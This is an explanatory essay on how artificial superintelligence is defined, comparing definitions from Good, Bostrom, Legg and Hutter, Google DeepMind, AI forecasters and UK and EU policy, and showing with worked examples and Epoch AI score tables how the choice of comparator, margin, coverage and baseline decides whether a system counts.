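# How artificial superintelligence is defined, and how a definition can decide the answer

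## What superintelligence means and what a definition must specify

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds human cognitive performance across nearly all domains. Most people who use the term would accept this definition but disagree about nearly every part of it. In September 2026, in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, MIT professor Max Tegmark warned that people are getting close to being outsmarted, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. They plainly disagree about the technology, but they may also be using different standards. Tegmark's example of something that would "certainly count" was an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all 8 billion people together. Mitchell thought AI was far from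 meeting even a lower standard, the general capabilities of humans.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

The usual starting point is the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage, including its closing proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

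organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces Good's forecast that, more probably than not, someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and his definition was strict enough to make that clear. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it did not come close to qualifying, because Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans in "all" intellectual activities.

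In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Most later writers quote this wording. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a critique of the book's central argument, calls the definition "provocative but fuzzy".

Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was more specific. It required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and it counted social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among those fields. The intellect could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue; ASI is the case in which it runs on machines. Companies and the scientific community did not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom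 denied that they are intellects and pointed out that they do many things worse than a single brain does; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

### General intelligence, superintelligence and savants

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the lower of the two thresholds. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines AGI as a system able to learn and carry out nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, and ASI as one whose cognitive abilities surpass those of humans in virtually all domains. It adds that an ASI can potentially set its own goals. This property is separate from ability, because a system could outperform everyone at everything and still only do what its users request.

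*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), makes the same distinction in more detail. It defines an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI as one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) makes two changes to Good's sentence to define an "intelligent machine". Fox lowers the required level of ability by replacing "far surpass" with "on a par with", and narrows the required range of activities by replacing "all" with "many, if not all". The resulting definition is close to what other writers call AGI.

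In practice the boundary is less clear, because machines do not improve evenly. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online discussion notes on Bostrom's book, argues that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a human at many of them, because its weakest skill will be the last to reach human level. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of the first AGI. So when a system crosses the AGI threshold, it could already look like a superintelligence on most tasks and like an ordinary person on the rest.

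A superhuman chess program is the opposite case, since it has one enormous strength and no others. Wilks (2019) explains that one of Bostrom's definitions has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) uses "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold are both savants. Genewein and colleagues likewise exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

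Some writers prefer to call savants "narrow superintelligence" and to reserve "general superintelligence" for broader systems. Sotos objects that this is wordier and corrupts the meaning that Good and Bostrom gave the idea. The objection is fair, because anyone who drops the word "narrow" can claim that superintelligence has existed since the first pocket calculators. Savants can still be dangerous, and Sotos's thesis is that savant software for biotechnology poses a nearer danger than any superintelligence.

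### A sentence with five blanks

Definitions of superintelligence differ in many small ways, but a usable one has to fill five places. It must name the tasks, the comparator (the person, group or earlier system that the AI has to beat), the margin of victory, the coverage (the share of tasks on which the AI must reach that margin) and the test conditions. Written out:

> The system outperforms ____ (comparator) by ____ (margin) on ____ (coverage) of ____ (tasks) when each side has ____ (time, money and tools).

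Good's definition goes into the sentence like this:

> On *intellectual activities*, the machine outperforms *any man however clever* by *far* in *all* of them, when each side works with *(nothing stated)*.

And Bostrom's, from 2014:

> The intellect outperforms *humans* by *a great deal* in *virtually all* of the *domains of interest*. The definition doesn't state *what each side works with*.

Good specified the comparator better. His machine must far surpass "all the intellectual activities" of "any man however clever", so it must beat the best chess player at chess and the best geometer at geometry. Since no one has ever combined those roles, a machine that merely tied with the leading specialist in every field would surpass any single person overall. It would still fail Good's test, because it would not far surpass those specialists in their own subjects. Genewein and colleagues consider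 nearly the same case, a system that performs at human-expert level but no higher across a broad set of tasks, and they place it between AGI and ASI.

In Bostrom's 2014 sentence, "humans" could mean the median adult or the best specialist alive. In 1998 he specified the best, and Wilks quotes a version with "the best current human minds", so there is little doubt about what he intended. But a reader who sees only the 2014 sentence can choose whichever comparison suits them.

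"Domains of interest" has a similar gap, since it does not specify whose interest counts. Benthall argues that, for Bostrom's argument about an intelligence explosion, the only domains that matter are those that bear on increasing intelligence itself. Bostrom's book also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would speed a takeoff: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system far beyond humans at those six might still write poor poetry. Whether it is a superintelligence depends on whether poetry is a domain of interest, which the definition does not specify.

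The margin is the worst specified of the five. "Far" and "greatly" have no unit. Scientific American's review describes several kinds of superiority that Bostrom considers, including a mind of higher quality, a team of Einstein-level geniuses, and an intelligence that produces general relativity within an hour. These would need different measurements, and a system could have one kind without the others. Some tasks also have a ceiling. A competent adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so a machine can far surpass that adult at the game only by moving faster. Taking Good's "all" literally, and counting only the quality of the result, therefore makes superintelligence impossible by definition, which Good surely did not intend.

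For coverage, the phrase "virtually all" at least suggests a percentage, but it leaves the exact figure open. Sotos illustrates the idea with a diagram in which an imaginary superintelligence exceeds human performance in 17 of 20 domains, or 85 percent. The diagram is only an illustration, and another author could reasonably require 19. The count also depends on how one divides the domains, since mathematics could be one domain or ten.

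Neither Good nor Bostrom mentions test conditions in these definitions. Genewein and colleagues show that these conditions matter because people become more capable as their technology improves. If the humans being compared with an ASI may use any technology, the standard it must meet rises as technology improves. At the extreme, humans could match an ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task.

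The DeepMind paper sets out the conditions explicitly. At a minimum, an ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. It should also finish in less time, perhaps a tenth as much or less. This specifies the comparator and most of the conditions, and it puts a number on one kind of margin, speed. "Virtually all" tasks remains as vague as it was in Bostrom. The standard is fairly definite, but nobody could run it as a test, because that would require assembling the experts, taking away every tool newer than 2010 and waiting ten years. This is no great fault in the paper, which explicitly offers only a rough characterization, but it would be a serious one in a claim that a particular system had met the standard.

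An invented example shows how these choices can change the verdict on a system even when its test results stay the same. Suppose that researchers test a system in 20 domains. It greatly exceeds the median adult in all 20, the best unaided specialist in 17, and the best specialist with a computer and a month to work in 9. On Bostrom's 2014 wording, with "humans" read as ordinary adults, the system is a superintelligence. Compared with the best unaided specialists, it still qualifies if 17 out of 20 is "virtually all". It does not qualify on Good's wording, because it does not greatly exceed those specialists in the other three domains. If the specialists have a computer and a month to work, it fails on either wording, because 9 out of 20 is not "virtually all".

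A definition must also specify whether its threshold changes over time. A fixed-standard definition keeps the same threshold as AI improves, for example by comparing AI with experts limited to the tools of 2010. In a capability-relative definition, the threshold depends on what AI systems or the people using them can currently do, so the same system might count as superintelligent one year and ordinary the next. The choice matters in practice now that politicians want to use the word in legislation. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

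Writing for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence would be the last invention people need to make, since "by definition" it would be much better at inventing than they are. This is sound as a conditional: if a system meets a definition that includes being better at inventing, then it is better at inventing. But a system might meet only a looser definition, say by beating median adults on a set of written tests, and somebody might then credit it with everything that follows from the stricter one. They would be calling it the last invention people need to make because both definitions use the word "superintelligence", without having measured its ability to invent. How can we tell whether a claim that AI has reached the threshold reports a finding or merely follows from the wording?

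## Definitions that use a fixed standard

A fixed-standard definition sets a threshold that nobody can move after seeing a result. This gives some protection against a conclusion that merely follows from the wording, provided the definition also makes clear what would count as falling short. Existing definitions range from a formula that doesn't refer to people to milestones that a company could check against its own staff.

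### The Legg–Hutter measure

The most abstract standard comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which says informally that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. It takes turns with an environment, which sends it observations and rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter argue that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

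They then combine an agent's results in all possible environments into one score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent.
- $\mu$ (mu) is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
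- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, the "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
- $\Sigma$ (sigma) means that we add up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$.
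- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which would be the correct answer on an intelligence test, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

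On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess carries little weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires knowing the shortest program that describes each environment. To know that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run forever without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it difficult to build a practical test and look for a version that a computer can estimate.

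The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem, because a better approximation would not remove it. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines adds at most a constant to $K$, and that this constant is small for reasonable machines. The constant is the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. But $K$ is in the exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

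Changing the machine used to describe the environments can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents do equally well in every environment except a maze and a card game. Agent A earns the full reward in the maze and nothing in the card game, while agent B does the opposite. A scores higher on a machine where the maze takes 5 bits to describe and the card game takes 15, but B scores higher on a machine where those lengths are swapped.

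Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can decide an agent's score. They studied AIXI, an idealized agent designed by Hutter that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They built an environment that gives an agent no further reward if it opens with AIXI's first move, and full reward if it opens with any other. They then chose a reference machine for the measure that puts nearly all the weight on that environment. Under that measure, AIXI scores close to 0, and an agent that makes any other opening move scores close to 1. They also showed that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of machine. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

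A defender can object that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but found no satisfactory test of what makes a machine natural. One could accept only machines that a short program can imitate on some agreed machine, but someone would still have to choose the agreed machine.

Other critics object to the weights themselves. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few at or below 100 bits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

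### A continuum with no exact threshold

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the measure as a background scale. AGI lies at one point on it, ASI lies much higher, and "Universal AI", the theoretical maximum that AIXI represents, is at the top. They argue that because intelligence forms a continuum, they do not need to state the exact score at which AGI or ASI begins, as long as the two are far apart. They do not use the score literally, and they acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

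A definition without a pass mark is reasonable for a paper about possible routes from AGI to ASI, since the paper can describe those routes without saying exactly where ASI begins. It is much less useful to a legislator who wants to ban ASI, or to anyone deciding whether a company has built it, because no score could show that a system had failed to qualify.

The paper does set a threshold elsewhere, where it compares a system with large groups of experts limited to the technology of 2010. The system must outperform such a group on "virtually all" tasks, so it would fail if the group could match it on more than a few.

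Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system would qualify if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of people. This would be easier to test than the comparison with 2010, because researchers could give the system to a group of experts, and it would fail if they improved its results. Genewein and colleagues set this definition aside partly because people might keep improving the results of very capable systems for a long time, which could make the standard much harder to meet. They also worry that readers would take "obsolescence" too literally, when people would still be needed to get work out of the system that people find useful.

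### Scales that compare AI with people

Most fixed standards compare a machine with humans. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sorts a machine's performance in a domain into five grades. A subhuman machine does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman machine always beats most people and usually beats everyone. A strongly superhuman machine beats everyone by a significant margin, and an optimal one performs as well as is possible. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

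The "optimal" grade solves the problem that noughts and crosses poses for Good's definition, because a machine that never loses is optimal and so passes. But the grades leave a gap. A chess program that always loses to the world champion and always beats everyone else is too good to be par-human but does not qualify as weakly superhuman.

Arbital is unusually clear about what would count against a claim of superintelligence. If a person can reliably predict the direction in which a system's estimates will be wrong, the system is almost certainly not superintelligent. Similarly, if a person can find a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one we expect it to follow, we should normally conclude that a superintelligence would not follow the expected plan. Because the definition covers every domain, a system does not qualify if there is even one where it is neither optimal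 nor clearly better than everybody. The entry does not list the domains or specify how large a "significant margin" is.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaces the grades with percentiles. Its table separates narrow systems from general ones and ranks the systems in each group by the share of people they outperform. Its examples reflect the systems available in 2023.

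| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
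| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

From level 2 to level 4, the percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. At level 5, a general system that is only slightly better than the best person counts as an ASI in this table, whereas Arbital's definition would require a significant lead.

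Showing that a system has not reached a level requires finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. At level 5 this presumably means several tasks at which somebody still equals or beats the machine. It is less clear what would show that a system *has* reached a level. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, and they decline to fix the share of tasks that a system must pass. In the main text they refer to "the majority" of a future benchmark, while in a footnote they expect the share to be very high but probably below 100 percent. A system that passed 60 percent of the tasks would meet the standard in the main text but fall short of the share expected in the footnote.

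The table also has no grades of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it in 2025 for treating systems as either narrow or general and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

Later work has tried to supply the missing tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to divide human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities. Test results are converted into a score from 0 to 100 percent, and only a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI, so failure is easy to recognize. AI systems at the time could solve roughly half of the assessments. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the DeepMind table, also starts from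 a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

Neither approach extends easily to superintelligence. An AGI and a far more capable system could both score 100 percent, and a list of human abilities leaves out abilities that people lack. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that an ASI might be able to communicate with animals, which they would count as outperforming all humans.

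### Milestones and a unit for the margin

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses milestones closer to everyday work. Most of them concern an "AGI project", meaning a company or team trying to build AGI.

- An **Automated Coder** can replace the project's entire coding staff. A system fails if the project still needs people to write code.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** can do all the project's AI research and matches its best human researcher in "research taste", the judgment needed to choose directions and experiments. A system fails if human researchers still contribute something it cannot.
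- A **Superintelligent AI Researcher** is better than the project's top researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. A smaller lead is a failure.
- A **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It fails if experts still beat it at more than a few.
- An **artificial superintelligence** is better than the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

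For an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", the same group's *Timelines Forecast* for AI 2027 required an AI to finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Using the gap between the median professional and the best human to set the margin improves on "far" and "greatly" because it gives the margin a size. Suppose the median professional solves 10 problems in a month and the best human solves 40. The gap is 30, so an ASI must beat the best human by twice that, or 60, and solve 100. A system that solves 70 would surpass every human but would not qualify as an ASI.

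The threshold for ASI depends on how we measure the gap between the two people. The best human solves 40 problems, which is 30 more than the other person solves, or four times as many. Twice the 30-problem difference is 60, so an ASI would have to solve 100 problems. If we measure the gap as a ratio instead, doubling it means multiplying by four twice, and an ASI would have to solve 16 times as many problems as the best human, or 640. Anyone who uses this unit has to state the scale before testing the system, because otherwise the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 640.

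Tests with a maximum score cause a different problem, because the score required of an ASI can exceed the maximum. If the median professional gets 90 out of 100 and the best human gets 98, an ASI would need 114. No system could pass, so researchers would need a harder test. Noughts and crosses avoids this problem because competent players never lose. The gap between the median and the best is therefore zero, and a machine only has to match them.

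### What the definition does to a forecast

These choices affect the dates that people quote for advanced AI. The clearest example is a series of surveys of AI researchers that began with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which defines "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The surveys also ask about "full automation of labor". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines this as the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey asked respondents to consider whether this was feasible, regardless of adoption, and to ignore any part of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as eligibility for a jury.

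The table lists those two definitions alongside some other milestones. The 2047 date and everything from the third row down, except the 2022 survey, come from AI Futures Project. Metaculus and Manifold are websites where people forecast future events.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
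| Superhuman coder | AI Futures Project's earlier model | 2027 to 2028 |
| Superhuman coder | AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 | 2032 |
| AGI, on a mixture of questions | Metaculus and Manifold, as of December 2025 | 2030 |
| Full automation of labor | AI researchers, 2022 | 2164 |

The two figures from 2023 are 69 years apart, although they come from the same survey. A newspaper could cite that survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2047, or that they expect it in 2116.

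The second definition, full automation, describes nearly the same event as the first, high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers' forecasts put it almost seventy years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The order of the questions may partly explain the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. There was a similar gap in the 2017 paper, where the average forecast gave full automation a 50 percent chance within 122 years, much later than high-level machine intelligence.

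Other differences in the table do not come from definitions. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier while its definition stayed the same, so the change must come from the respondents, through either new opinions or a different sample. The AI Futures Project kept the same milestone for a superhuman coder but moved its date by about four or five years, mostly because it changed how its model treats the automation of AI research.

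The 17-year gap between 2030 on the forecasting sites and 2047 in the survey can't be attributed to the definition alone. Different people made the two forecasts, more than two years apart, in answer to different questions. The figures don't show how much of the gap is due to each of these differences.

Even for a single forecaster, how much the definition matters depends on how soon that person expects ASI to follow the first milestone. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 60 percent chance that ASI would arrive less than three years after an Automated Coder. Choosing one milestone over the other would then change the date by less than three years, but in the remaining 40 percent of cases, where ASI takes longer or never arrives, it could change the forecast by decades.

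### Whether a fixed standard is neutral

Somebody has to choose a fixed standard, and a different choice could reverse the verdict on whether a system is superintelligent. The standard can still seem neutral because it treats every system alike and its author cannot adjust it later.

Suppose a system narrowly beats the best human at every cognitive task where improvement is possible. It meets the DeepMind table's requirement for ASI, but Arbital's definition excludes it because its lead is too small. The AI Futures Project would class it as a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, one step short of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and ASI unless it also beat very large groups of experts. The Legg–Hutter measure would give it a score, but nobody can calculate that score, and the measure sets no threshold for superintelligence. A company could therefore announce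 superintelligence and a critic could deny it, with both citing a fixed standard and reporting the test results accurately.

A similar disagreement arose over AGI in 2023. Morris and colleagues describe an article in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could discuss so many topics and attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues agreed that the models were general but thought they were too unreliable, and placed them at the lowest of the five levels. The two sides disagreed about whether a definition of AGI should require a given standard of performance as well as breadth.

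The choice of tasks can be just as decisive. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen. A system that could do all the world's office work but had no robot body would fail that test. The surveys' "every task" would also exclude it, but the AI Futures definition of ASI would not, because that definition covers only cognitive tasks.

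The threshold also depends on which humans are used for comparison. "Skilled adults", "the best humans" and "the median professional" each set a different one. The tools those people may use matter too. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test should have tools, including AI-powered ones, and suggest that the answer may vary with the task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it may be more informative to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance software than with one who has none. But if the comparison always uses the latest software, the standard changes as the software does, even if the definition's wording stays the same.

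## Definitions relative to current capabilities

A definition that measures AI against what currently exists has to specify whether "currently" refers to when the definition was written or when it is applied. Suppose a runner sets out to beat the current world record for the mile. She can succeed if she means the record on the day she made her plan, and nothing that happens later will change that. But if she means the record on whatever day somebody asks, she can't succeed, because once she beats the record, her own time becomes the record.

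"Far better than current AI" has the same ambiguity, because the baseline can be dated or moving. A dated baseline uses the capabilities that exist at a stated date, such as 1 January 2026, and works like a fixed standard from then on. The DeepMind comparison with experts limited to the technology of 2010 is an example. A moving baseline uses whatever capabilities exist each time somebody applies the definition.

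### Bostrom's use of "current"

Bostrom uses the word "current" in two of his definitions. One requires a superintelligence to greatly outperform "the best current human minds". The word matters, even though human minds change slowly, because he thinks that ways of improving them, such as genetic selection, could at best produce relatively weak forms of superintelligence. This makes sense only if "current" refers to people in his own time. If it referred to whoever was alive at the time, the enhanced people would be the best current minds, and they could not greatly outperform themselves.

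Human test scores may also change without genetic selection. Wilks mentions the Flynn effect, the claim that people everywhere improve at IQ tests by several percent a decade, so the tests need constant recalibration. He notes that many researchers dispute this and that the effect may be an artifact of testing. If it is real, an AI would need more right answers every decade to match "current" people.

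The date matters more in Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, which is a system made of many smaller intellects. Its overall performance must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Bostrom sets this threshold relative to the early twenty-first century. Neither a 50 percent increase in the world's population nor a teaching method that fitted six hours of school into four would come close to reaching it.

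He then applies an older baseline, the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age. The world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since then. On this basis alone, he writes, one could regard present humanity's collective intelligence as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline". Whether today's eight billion people are close to a superintelligence therefore depends on the date used as the baseline.

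Bostrom's imaginary planet MegaEarth illustrates the same point about the future. It has our communication technology but a million times our population, and if one person in 10 billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, it has 700,000 such geniuses alive at once. Bostrom counts its civilization as a collective superintelligence. An inhabitant who read "current" as a moving baseline would disagree, because MegaEarth's own capabilities would be the current ones.

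### Frontier AI in British and European policy

Governments have also used relative definitions, although for a lower threshold than superintelligence. For its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Article 3(64) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

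Both definitions require a model to match the best models rather than far exceed them, so an existing model can qualify. Which models qualify depends on whether the baseline moves as new models appear. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, allows a rough check because it combines results from many tests into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score at the time of the UK summit, with 126.19 points. If "today" in the UK definition means 2023, frontier AI now includes Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's smaller models, which scores 130.83. If the baseline moves, GPT-4 stopped being frontier AI in February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51.

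The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since then, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. If "frontier AI" strictly means the current leader, a typical leading model would qualify only for that long. A government would presumably include models close behind the leader, but neither definition specifies how close.

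With a moving baseline, a developer's legal duties could change because a competitor released a new model. The AI Act reduces this problem by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can change this threshold and can also designate models below it.

The number is predictable, but it becomes a worse proxy for the definition over time, because developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. In an edition of its data from around July 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about a sixth as many. Of the two, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above the European threshold, yet Kimi K2.5 scores higher on the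 index (148.38 versus 141.83).

### Far beyond whatever now exists

Superintelligence requires more than matching the best, and adding a margin to a moving baseline has an odd result. Let $B(t)$ be the score of the best system that exists at time $t$, and let $m$ be the margin that counts as "far beyond". A system with score $s$ is then a superintelligence if

$$s > B(t) + m, \qquad m > 0.$$

But if the system exists at time $t$, it is one of the systems that $B(t)$ covers, so $s$ is at most $B(t)$ and no existing system can meet the definition. Even a machine that had settled every open question in mathematics would fail, because it would itself be an existing system. Anyone who defines superintelligence as "AI far beyond anything we have" can therefore truthfully say every year that it has not arrived, whatever has been built.

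One way to avoid this problem is to require that a system be far more capable than every *other* system. An existing system could meet this definition, but whether it did would depend on its lead over the others. If two companies built equally powerful machines in the same week, neither machine would be a superintelligence. If one company then shut its machine down, the other company's machine would become one.

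Another way to avoid this problem is to compare the system only with publicly available AI. A company's unreleased system could then qualify as a superintelligence, but it would stop qualifying on release because it would become part of the baseline.

### Well beyond last year's best

A more promising version compares a system with the best one from a year earlier, so an existing system can pass. The test measures how fast AI is improving rather than how capable it is, even though the requirement sounds demanding.

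Epoch AI sets the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch, a score is an abstract number on its own, but it can be converted into the result a model with that score would be expected to get on a particular benchmark. For illustration, a definition could call a model a superintelligence if it scores at least 15 points more than the best model available a year before its release. That margin is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

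The table applies this test to some of the models that led the index when they came out, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The Claude models are Anthropic's and the rest are OpenAI's.

| Model | Released | Score | Best model a year earlier | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | GPT-4 (126.19) | 16.48 | Pass |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00) | 20.00 | Pass |
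| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | o1-mini (136.64) | 13.65 | Fail |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | o1-mini (136.64) | 18.43 | Pass |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | o1 (142.67) | 13.55 | Fail |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | o1 (142.67) | 15.88 | Pass |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | o3 (147.06) | 14.65 | Fail |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | o3 (147.06) | 15.42 | Pass |

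Every model in the table scores higher than the one above it, but from GPT-5 onward the results alternate between pass and fail. o1 would count as a superintelligence with 142.67 points, even though GPT-5.3 Codex would not with 156.22. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing two days after the date of this edition, passes with about 167 points, compared with GPT-5's 150.

The reason is that each model is compared with the best model available a year earlier, so the baseline depends on the release date. When GPT-5 came out, the baseline was still Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By the time GPT-5 Pro came out, o1-mini was more than a year old and had become the baseline. GPT-5 Pro was slightly better than GPT-5 but failed because the baseline had risen by more than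 six points in two months.

A little algebra shows that the level drops out completely when progress is steady. If the best score starts at $B_0$ and rises by $r$ points a year, then $B(t) = B_0 + rt$, and the lead over the previous year is

$$B(t) - B(t-1) = (B_0 + rt) - (B_0 + r(t-1)) = r.$$

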